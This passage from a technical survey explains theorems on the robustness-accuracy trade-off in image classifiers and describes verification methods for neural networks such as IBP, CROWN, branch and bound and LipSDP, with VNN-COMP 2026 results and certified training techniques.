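In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove a theorem in the opposite direction, assuming only that the classes are separated. They call a distribution r-separated if any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For every such distribution, they prove that there is a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy at radius r.

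The proof uses a classifier that chooses the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the input. An unchanged input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. A change smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier's answer stays the same. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues lacks this separation. Its two classes overlap because x₁ is sometimes wrong and normal distributions extend without limit.

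Yang and colleagues then used the max norm to measure the separation in four image datasets. These include SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of a large photograph collection.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
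| Handwritten digits | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Every distance exceeds 2ε once a handful of duplicate or very noisy images are removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic.

That conclusion goes further than the measurements. In the max norm, a distance of 0.212 means only that two images differ by that much in at least one colour value, and two unrelated photographs nearly always do. The theorem concerns all possible images of a class, but the table covers only a finite sample, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that images close to another class must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. But Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images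 invalid after an attack at ε = 8/255, so a change within that radius can move some images outside their class as people see it. The theorem also proves only that a good classifier exists, not that one can be found from 50,000 images. A new image of a cat may well be closer to a known image of a dog than to any known image of a cat.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, allow the two classes to overlap. They compare the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error, with the classifier that has the lowest possible robust error, without restricting the form of either. In any bounded region, the two decision boundaries are within a constant times √ε of each other if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and within a constant times ε if it is smooth. Two of the three researchers had earlier proved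 a bound proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), which hardly shrinks with ε when the input dimension d is in the thousands.

This result limits how far the boundary moves but not the error, because a short move through a region with many inputs can misclassify many of them. It does not contradict the construction with one strong feature, because the theorem requires continuous densities and that feature has only two values. Morris and colleagues describe the construction as a result about linear classifiers, but it covers all classifiers. Their theorem also requires the gap between the two class densities to grow steadily with distance from the boundary. Their version for finite data may require as many as 1/ε^(3d) samples, a number with more than 13,000 digits for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

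### How many examples robustness needs

Even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, learning it can take more data than learning one that is only accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for two overlapping normal distributions in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. An input with label y is drawn from a normal distribution centred at yθ, where θ is an unknown d-dimensional vector of length √d. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, a small constant times d^(1/4).

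One example (x, y) is enough to reach 99% clean accuracy with a linear classifier whose weights are yx, which is θ plus noise. On a fresh input, the score in favour of the right label is about d, the squared length of θ. Noise shifts the score by about σ²√d, which is a small constant times d, so the sign is nearly always right.

An attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With one example, each weight is mostly noise of size σ, so the attack lowers the score by about εσd, which exceeds d once ε is larger than about 1/σ. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n and the attack's effect to about εσd/√n. This is less than d when n exceeds ε²σ², which is a constant times ε²√d.

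Proving that no other method needs far fewer examples is harder. Schmidt and colleagues show that if n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, barely better than always giving the same answer. With so few examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is small in every coordinate. An adversary can shift each input by that estimate, in the direction opposite to its label, and make the two classes look the same to a learner that has seen only those examples. For a CIFAR-10 image √d is about 55, but the theorem does not specify the constants, and photographs do not follow this distribution.

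More data removes the difficulty in this model, but not in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues. Experiments by Schmidt and colleagues on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, broadly fit the theory. As the training set grew, clean accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did.

Much of the extra data needs no labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust risk into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does, and only the accuracy part involves labels. They prove that, in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, robust learning with enough unlabelled data needs almost as few labels as ordinary learning. They also report better accuracy under attack on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Robust self-training, the method in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff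 Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), uses an ordinary network to label the additional images and then trains a robust network on all the data. According to the review of methods in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), this kind of training improves the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

Synthetic images also appear to help. The leaderboard's top network, trained with synthetic images, is about one point less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network on the same list. For the large network of Mądry and colleagues, trained on CIFAR-10's own images, the gap was about eight points. The newer network also used far more computation, so we cannot attribute the smaller gap to the synthetic images alone.

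However, more data does not always narrow the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that a larger training set can raise or lower a robust model's clean accuracy, and cites a proof that the gap can widen. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar effect on handwritten digits, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were scarce and reduced it when they were plentiful. Their construction suggests this is because an ordinary network needs many examples to learn which class each weak feature indicates, while a robust network does not use that information.

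### A limit on one of the losses

TRADES mixes accuracy and stability with a weight whose effect is hard to predict. A constrained formulation instead minimises the clean loss subject to an explicit limit on the robust loss:

minimise E[loss(x, y; w)] subject to E[ max over δ in Δ of loss(x + δ, y; w) ] ≤ c.

The robust-learning experiments in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) used limits found by trial and error to reach chosen accuracies under attack. One can also exchange the roles. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, minimise the robust loss and require the clean loss to stay at or below a limit ρ. Their algorithm, DALE, minimises

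robust loss + ν · (clean loss − ρ)

and adjusts the weight ν during training. If the clean loss is above ρ, ν rises and pushes it down. Once the clean loss is below ρ, ν falls and the algorithm can concentrate on robustness. For the robust loss, DALE adds noise to the gradient steps of PGD, so that it samples many changes and favours those with a high loss.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, under a 20-step PGD attack. In the last two rows, ν stays fixed.

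| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, ρ = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE, ν fixed at 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| DALE, ν fixed at 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

Loosening the limit ρ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by 3.9 points and raises accuracy under attack by 3.3 points. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports the same pattern for a larger network. At ρ = 0.8, DALE beats both PGD and TRADES on both measures, so those methods had not achieved the best performance possible with this network. Robey and colleagues credit the adaptive weight, but the evidence for this is weaker. The version with ν fixed at 0.1 beats the adaptive one at ρ = 0.5 on both measures. Raising the fixed weight on the clean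 loss to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy as well as accuracy under attack, which is hard to explain as a trade-off.

DALE has a theoretical guarantee that a hand-tuned penalty lacks. With high probability, at least one exact solution of the training problem has a clean loss on fresh data of at most ρ plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. This assumes that the loss is convex in the network's output, that some network has a clean loss strictly below ρ, that the family of networks can closely approximate an average of any two members, and that both losses on the sample are close to their true values. Gradient training may not find an exact solution, and limiting the loss doesn't directly fix the accuracy. Another way to reduce the conflict between robustness and accuracy is to require the network to resist most changes in the set instead of all of them.

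### Where the cost comes from

A loss of clean accuracy is due to the data distribution and the chosen uncertainty set if it remains with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier. Many weak features can produce such a loss even if the attack cannot reverse their correlation with the label, as it does in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues. Suppose one feature has mean y and 100 others have mean 0.1y, all independent and normal with variance 1. The best clean classifier weights each feature by its mean and is right 92.1% of the time, but an attack with ε = 0.1 cuts this to 73.8%. The most robust linear classifier ignores the 100 weak features, since the attack can cancel them all. It scores 81.6% under attack and 84.1% on unchanged inputs, 8 points below the best clean classifier.

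*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a related result for simplified versions of the networks behind language models, which learn a classification task from examples in their input. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training leaves their clean error a fixed amount above the minimum, except in one special case. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that theorists have worked out the trade-off precisely for linear models.

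A shortage of data has a different effect: the network is robust on its training images but fragile on new ones. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that, under attack, correctly classified about 93% of training images but only 43.5% of test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise identifies the difficulty as learning robust classifiers that generalise.

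Restricting the network can itself make robustness harder to achieve. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second distribution, in which every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with a class pattern slightly more than half the time. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate, and it cannot resist changes beyond a small radius. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough to make it robust. In their experiments, a similar rounding layer greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Morris and colleagues cite a theorem by Nakkiran in which robustness and accuracy also conflict for linear classifiers. Nakkiran attributed the conflict to the simplicity of these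 classifiers.

The training method is at fault when a different method improves both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack with the same network and data. Yang and colleagues achieved this on SVHN by adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. It raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the best accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32%, but clean accuracy barely changed, at 84.69%, and was still about nine points below that of ordinary training. Tsipras and colleagues mixed unchanged images into each training batch, but this only moved the network to a different point on the trade-off. At ε = 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.57% to 84.72% while accuracy under attack fell from 41.93% to 37.56%. Training for provable robustness has a further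 drawback, which appears in the measured trade-off between clean and certified accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, better methods and more data have each recovered some of the lost clean accuracy, so the data distribution cannot be responsible for all of the loss. Nobody knows how much of the loss it does cause, because nobody has determined the highest clean accuracy compatible with a given robust accuracy on real photographs.

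## Proofs that a trained network is robust

The theorems so far concern distributions and every possible classifier for them. An engineer usually has one trained network with fixed weights and wants to know whether any allowed change to a given input can alter the network's answer. A verifier tries to prove that no such change exists, by calculating with sets of inputs instead of single ones.

### The gap between class scores

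*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) describes a property of a network as a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition selects a set of inputs, usually an infinite one, and the network's output must satisfy the postcondition for every input in that set.

For a classifier, the postcondition comes down to the sign of one number. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, subtract the score of each wrong class from the score of the correct one. The network is right over the whole uncertainty set exactly when the smallest of these gaps is positive:

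min over x′ within ε of x, and over every i ≠ y, of [score of y at x′ − score of i at x′] > 0.

Any positive lower bound on this minimum is a proof, so a verifier doesn't need its exact value.

A one-dimensional example shows how the main methods differ. Suppose the correct class has the score x + 2, the only wrong class has the score ReLU(x), and x may be anything from −1 to 1. The gap is

f(x) = (x + 2) − ReLU(x).

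For negative x the gap is x + 2, and for positive x it is 2. Its true range is therefore from 1 to 2, and the answer never changes. A verifier has to reach this conclusion without a graph, because a real image has thousands of inputs.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. It is easiest to write with the centre c = (l + u)/2 and the half-width r = (u − l)/2. An affine layer, which computes Wz + b, turns them into

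c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The new bounds are c′ − r′ and c′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it simply acts on both bounds:

l′ = max(0, l) and u′ = max(0, u).

IBP takes very little compute, since each affine layer needs two matrix multiplications instead of one. In the example, x + 2 lies between 1 and 3 and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, so IBP puts the gap between 0 and 3. A gap of 0 would be a tie, so the bound narrowly fails to prove the answer correct.

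The lower bound of 0 combines the smallest value of x + 2, at x = −1, with the largest value of ReLU(x), at x = 1, although no single input produces both. In a deep network the same mistake can recur at every layer, and the intervals may become too wide to prove anything. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that the bound can be quite weak for general networks, but show that it becomes tight when the network is trained with it.

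### Linear bounds and their slopes

CROWN avoids much of this error by keeping each bound as a linear function of the input. The method comes from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). Suppose earlier calculations have shown that the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU outputs z, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. Such a neuron is called stable and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron is unstable, and CROWN traps its output between two lines:

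αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through its kink. In the example l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2. Since f subtracts the ReLU, this gives a lower bound on the gap:

f(x) ≥ (x + 2) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 3)/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at x = −1, where it equals 1. This is the exact minimum, and it proves that the answer never changes. Because x appears in both terms and partly cancels, the calculation succeeds where IBP failed.

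In a deep network, CROWN starts from the gap and works backwards. It replaces each unstable ReLU with one of its two lines, using the upper line where the ReLU's coefficient is negative and the lower line where it is positive. It then substitutes the formula for the previous layer and repeats both steps until it has a lower bound on the gap, a·x′ + k, that depends only on the network's input x′. Over a max-norm ball of radius ε around x, the smallest value of this bound is a·x + k minus ε times the sum of the absolute entries of a.

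The slope α of the lower line affects how tight the bounds are. In the example it determines the upper bound on the gap:

f(x) ≤ (x + 2) − αx = 2 + (1 − α)x,

which is at most 3 − α. With α = 0 the upper bound is 3, no better than IBP's, and with α = 1 it is 2, which is exact. An earlier method called Fast-Lin gives both lines the same slope, here 1/2, and gets 2.5. CROWN includes Fast-Lin as a special case but can choose a different slope for each neuron. It also handles curved activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid.

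A robustness proof needs only the lower bound on the final gap, but that bound depends on both l and u for the hidden neurons. α-CROWN therefore improves the slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the proof is sound whenever the search stops.

### Branch and bound

Even with the best slopes, the lower bound may be below zero for a robust input. A verifier can then split the problem into smaller ones and bound each separately. In the example, splitting at x = 0 is enough for IBP to prove robustness. On the left half, x + 2 is at least 1 and the ReLU is 0, so the gap is at least 1. On the right half, x + 2 is at least 2 and the ReLU is at most 1, so the gap is again at least 1, which matches CROWN's lower bound.

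Branch and bound repeats this process. The verifier discards a piece once its lower bound is positive, splits any piece that remains undecided, and stops if it finds a counterexample. For a network with few inputs, it can split the input region directly. For images, it usually splits on unstable neurons, with one branch in which the neuron's input is at least 0 and another in which it is at most 0. Once every ReLU in a branch is fixed, the network is linear there and the verifier can calculate the minimum exactly. Given enough time, this search decides every property, so the verifier is called complete. But 50 unstable neurons can produce 2⁵⁰ branches, about a million billion.

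β-CROWN brings the condition that defines a branch into the linear bounds. On the branch where x is at most 0, the gap is x + 2. If the bounding step still lets x range from −1 to 1, it gives an upper bound of 3. Subtracting βx, with β at least 0, can only raise the expression on this branch, so x + 2 − βx is still a valid upper bound there. At β = 1 it equals 2 for every x, which is the exact maximum on the branch. The verifier adjusts β by gradient steps, as it does the slopes, and a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many branches at once.

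### Why exact verification is hard

The number of branches can grow very quickly, and finding the worst change is NP-hard, which suggests that no method can avoid this growth in every case. Running the network is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for feedforward ReLU networks, a result that Singh and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues.

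A logic puzzle called 3-SAT shows why. Each clause of the puzzle joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or", and a solution has to make every clause true. Let a network have one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For the clause "a or b or not c", a hidden neuron computes

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 when a is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network adds all these quantities together. The sum reaches zero for some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier that could always tell whether the sum stays positive would also solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem.

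The result concerns the worst case, and many practical networks are easier to verify because most of their neurons are stable on a small uncertainty set. The annual verification competition includes 100 networks built from such puzzles, with 2 to 100 variables. Four tools decided all 100 in 2026.

### A Lipschitz bound from robust control

Another kind of proof limits how fast the gap between the predicted class's score and the next-highest score can change as the input changes. If the gap at x is g, and moving the input by a distance d never changes the gap by more than Ld, then the gap stays positive for every change shorter than g/L. The number L is called a Lipschitz constant. Multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch distances gives a valid L, but it is often much larger than necessary.

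LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues published in 2019, tightens it with a device from robust control. Control engineers often replace a troublesome component with an inequality that it always satisfies, then prove their result for everything that satisfies the inequality. For a ReLU, suppose its input changes by u and its output by v. The output moves in the same direction as the input and by no more, so v(u − v) ≥ 0. In the example the change in f is u − v. The task is to find the smallest ρ for which some λ ≥ 0 satisfies

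(u − v)² − ρu² + 2λv(u − v) ≤ 0 for all u and v.

The last term is never negative for a real ReLU, so the inequality implies (u − v)² ≤ ρu², and L = √ρ is a Lipschitz constant. With ρ = 1 and λ = 1, the left-hand side simplifies to −v², so L = 1. This bound is exact because f has slope 1 for negative x and slope 0 for positive x. Bounding the two terms of f separately and adding their slopes would give L = 2.

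At x = 0 the gap is 2, so L = 1 certifies every change smaller than 2. This radius can't be improved, because the gap reaches zero at x = −2. L = 2 would certify a radius of only 1. In a network, each neuron has its own λ, and the inequality becomes the condition that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Minimising ρ under this condition is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve.

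A single Lipschitz constant applies to every input, so it only has to be computed once for a whole test set. But the constant must cover the steepest part of the network, even when the image being checked is far from it. The time needed to compute it also rises sharply with the number of neurons. The three leading tools in the 2026 competition rely mainly on linear bounds and related sets, combined with branch and bound.

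### Aircraft advisories: ACAS Xu

Singh and colleagues call a property local if it concerns the neighbourhood of one test input, and global if it does not depend on any particular test input. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the standard example where global properties are possible, because each input has a physical meaning.

Its 45 networks each have 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for four turns and for "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

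Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. One covers encounters in which another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and flying almost straight towards one's own, with both moving fast. The network must not choose "clear of conflict", so a verifier has to show that, at every point of this region, some other output is lower. A proof covers every such encounter, not only those near a recorded example. But it concerns a single advisory and doesn't show that the aircraft stay apart afterwards, which also depends on how they move.

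The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. In the original study, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 each tool had 116 seconds per problem, and three tools solved all of them, often within a few seconds. They proved the property in 139 problems and found a counterexample in the other 47, which gives a specific situation in which the network violates its specification.

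### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The organisers ran each tool on rented machines of equal cost, and ten of the teams chose a machine with a GPU. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The regular track had 3,373 instances across 24 benchmarks. An extended track had 245 instances across six other benchmarks, which fewer than half the participants had voted for.

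A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong verdict, and gets nothing if it runs out of time or stops without a verdict. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. Otherwise a benchmark of sentence classifiers would dominate, because it supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 regular instances. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it. The rules therefore accept a proof as correct unless someone refutes it, so some verifier errors could go unnoticed.

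| Tool | Score, regular track (maximum 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of instances decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |

α,β-CROWN combines the slope tuning and branch and bound described above with extra constraints that cut away impossible combinations of neuron values. For smaller networks it can also pass the problem to a general-purpose optimiser. It came first in the extended track as well, with the maximum score of 600.

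Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its two-person team built it in two months with Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. It uses many of the same ideas, including tuned slopes and branch and bound on a GPU, and it came within 3% of the winner's score.

PyRAT represents sets as zonotopes, which describe each neuron as a fixed value plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Sharing the unknowns captures how neurons vary together. In the example, the usual zonotope for the ReLU is x/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4. The gap becomes x/2 + 7/4 ± 1/4, which lies between 1 and 2.5, and the lower bound is again exact.

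SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN. It never splits the problem, so its results give some indication of how much branch and bound contributes. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 true properties. On a benchmark of malware classifiers it proved 120 of 121, so linear bounds alone are sometimes enough.

### Solved and unsolved benchmarks

α,β-CROWN decided every instance of 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks. These include ACAS Xu, the malware and sentence classifiers, and networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts or help to run databases. It also decided more than 98% of the instances on a benchmark about power grids. The next table shows its results on six benchmarks that are still unsolved and two that it solved completely.

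| Benchmark | Instances, 2026 | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided, 2026 | Undecided, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 75 |
| Networks trained for provability | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 | not included |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 71 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 | 27 |
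| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 25 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could already verify. This makes the remaining sets harder, so the undecided shares do not estimate how often a verifier would fail on ordinary test images. On traffic signs, where the networks use a sign function that jumps between −1 and +1, every verdict was a counterexample, and no tool proved any instance robust.

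The second row of the table is perhaps the most discouraging, because its networks came from training methods meant to make verification easier. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out. For the worst network, 14.33% of runs timed out and certified accuracy was 60.28%, so its true robust accuracy could be anything from 60.28% to 74.61%. The competition instances were deliberately chosen to include many of the slow cases.

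*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports the same winner, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The regular track had 16 benchmarks that year, all of which returned in 2026, some of them revised. On these 16, α,β-CROWN decided 95.4% of instances in 2025 and 96.5% in 2026. Most of the gain came from CIFAR-100. The gain may not be entirely due to improvements in the tool, because the numbers of true and false properties changed on many benchmarks, which suggests that the organisers drew new instances.

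The tools ranked below the winner changed more. In 2025, PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU and decided 40 of the 194 instances in the database and networking benchmark. In 2026, it ran with a GPU and decided 163. The improvement came from both the new hardware and a year of work on the software.

### Benchmark networks and networks in use

The competition's networks range from a flight controller with 275 parameters to the image classifier VGG-16, with 138 million. VGG-16 is a real design from 2014 that takes photographs with 150,528 input values, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But some of these properties let only a single pixel change, so their proofs involve far fewer unstable neurons than a proof over a ball in which every pixel can change. Language models in everyday use are much larger than VGG-16, with billions of parameters and sometimes more than a trillion.

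A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The two vision transformers in the competition have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, yet they were the hardest networks for α,β-CROWN. A transformer computes attention weights from its input and multiplies them by other quantities that also depend on the input. Bounding a product of two uncertain numbers is harder than bounding a ReLU, and the softmax function that produces the attention weights must also be approximated.

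The transformers in this benchmark had to be simplified a good deal. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, while the standard base model has twelve layers, twelve heads and about 86 million parameters. They also use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by a quantity computed from the input, whereas batch normalisation uses fixed numbers after training and is therefore just another affine step.

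The two networks classify only 59.78% and 62.21% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly. The perturbation radius is 1/255, an eighth of the usual radius for attacks on this dataset. The designers also removed images for which a strong PGD attack found an error. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 instances undecided after 100 seconds each. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, and Ladner and colleagues list no counterexamples to them, but no other tool proved more than 123.

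## Experiments in training networks for provability

A network can resist attacks well and still be almost impossible to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 against a ten-step PGD attack at ε = 2/255. The network classified 73.26% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500. Another network of the same design, trained partly on interval bounds, classified 70.71% correctly under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified 64.4% of the same 500 images.

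Certified training puts a verifier's bounds into the training loss, so that lowering the loss also makes the network easier to verify.

### Two networks with the same outputs

The one-dimensional example from the comparison of verifiers shows how a robust network can be hard to verify. There the gap between the correct score and the wrong one was f(x) = (x + 2) − ReLU(x), for x from −1 to 1. Its true minimum is 1, but IBP gives a lower bound of 0. A network with different weights could compute the same gap as

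f(x) = 2 − ReLU(−x).

Both formulas give x + 2 for negative x and 2 for positive x. With the new formula, however, IBP bounds ReLU(−x) between 0 and 1, and therefore the gap between 1 and 2, which is exact. Unlike the new formula, the old one subtracts two quantities that rise together, and IBP does not account for the resulting cancellation.

An attack finds the same worst point in both networks, with the same loss, so attack training doesn't favor the weights that are easier to verify. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, measured the effect on networks that classify handwritten digits. For each image they computed a zonotope containing every output that a small input change could produce. Its average size was 276 for a network trained with TRADES and 4.8 for one trained with IBP. Yet the TRADES network had the smallest Lipschitz constant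 of the four they compared, which suggests that its bounds were loose and its outputs varied less than the size of its zonotopes would indicate.

### Minimising an upper bound

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the gaps between the correct class's score and the other scores:

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−gap to class i)), with the sum over all wrong classes i.

A smaller gap always means a larger loss. If a verifier supplies a lower bound for every gap, the loss computed from these bounds cannot be smaller than the true worst-case loss. An attack can only understate the worst case. Therefore

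attack loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ bound loss.

In the example, an attack finds the worst point, x = −1, where the gap is 1 and the loss is log(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.31. The bound loss is log 2, or 0.69, for the old formula and 0.31 for the new one. Minimising the bound loss therefore favours the new weights even though the outputs are identical.

IBP training, the method of Gowal and colleagues, computes the bound loss from intervals and sends gradients back through the interval calculation. It cannot start at the full radius, because in an untrained network the intervals grow so quickly from layer to layer that training becomes unstable. The algorithm starts at ε = 0 and raises ε gradually during a ramp-up phase, which originally took hundreds of epochs. The loss is also a mixture,

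κ · clean loss + (1 − κ) · bound loss,

in which κ falls during the ramp-up, so that the network first learns to classify and only later has to be provable. Later work shortened the schedule. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a group led by Shi achieved this in 2021 with smaller starting weights, batch normalisation, and a penalty on intervals that grow too fast. Current methods usually raise ε exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly after that.

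CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers but computes the final gaps with CROWN's backward pass, which gives tighter bounds for moderate extra computation. The original version gradually moves from these bounds to plain interval bounds during the ramp-up, so the tighter bounds mainly steady the early epochs.

### Why looser bounds can train better

Methods based on tight linear bounds have consistently produced worse networks than IBP, even though tighter bounds are closer to the worst-case loss that training is supposed to minimise. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* cites two explanations.

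One is that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below by a line with slope α. A common rule sets α to 1 if the upper end u of the neuron's range is farther from zero than the lower end l, and to 0 otherwise. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so a tiny change in u can switch α between 0 and 1, which makes the upper bound on the gap jump between 3 and 2. If later layers use this bound, the jump reaches the loss, and a gradient computed on one side of the jump gives little information about the loss on the other side. IBP's upper bound stays near 3 and changes smoothly.

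The other explanation is that IBP training makes the intervals tighter. A network can lower its bound loss by avoiding cancellations, as the new formula for f does, and after enough training the intervals are no longer very loose. Training on tighter bounds has less of this effect because those bounds already account for some of the cancellation.

IBP training also penalises robust networks whose intervals are wide, which restricts the functions it can learn and usually results in low clean accuracy. De Palma points to evidence that tighter bounds allow richer networks, and to attempts to smooth the loss so that training can take advantage of the tighter bounds. Keeping the interval bounds but relying on them less has been more successful so far.

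### SABR and MTL-IBP

*Certified Training: Small Boxes Are All You Need* (2022) introduced SABR, which computes interval bounds over a small box instead of the whole uncertainty set. The box has a radius τ smaller than ε. A PGD attack searches for an adversarial point within ε − τ of the image, so that a box of radius τ around this point fits inside the uncertainty set. The training loss uses only the IBP bounds for that box.

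With ε = 1 and τ = 0.1, an attack on the old formula for f moves to x = −0.9, so the box runs from −1 to −0.8. In this box, ReLU(x) is 0 and x + 2 is at least 1, so IBP gives the exact minimum, whereas it gave 0 over the full range. The box here contains the worst point, but in a deep network it might not. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) notes that SABR's loss is therefore not a sound bound, but that its smaller approximation errors restrict the network less and improve both clean and certified accuracy.

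MTL-IBP mixes the two losses directly:

(1 − α) · attack loss + α · bound loss.

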